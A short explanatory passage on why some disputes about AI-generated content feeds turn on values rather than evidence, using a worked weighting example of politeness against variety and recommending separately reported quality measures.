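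Some people would still disagree if every study were complete, because they value different things. Suppose that one feed scores 9 out of 10 for politeness and 4 for variety, and another scores 6 for politeness and 8 for variety. If w is the weight someone gives to politeness and the rest goes to variety, the two feeds are equally good when:

9w + 4(1 − w) = 6w + 8(1 − w)

This gives w = 4/7, or about 57%. Anyone who gives politeness more weight than that will prefer the first feed, and anyone who gives it less will prefer the second. Researchers can measure the scores, but they can't discover the correct value of w.

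Studies can't settle some of the disagreements in this debate because they are about values. People can disagree about whether a hundred thousand people enjoying a silly video makes up for one person giving up a prescribed treatment, or whether losing influence matters if everyone is content with the result. An accuracy test won't change the mind of someone who objects to AI content simply because a machine made it.

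Surveys can show how many people hold each view, but not who is right. Researchers can help by publishing separate results for accuracy, hostility, variety and human authorship instead of a single quality score, which depends on how someone chose to weight them.
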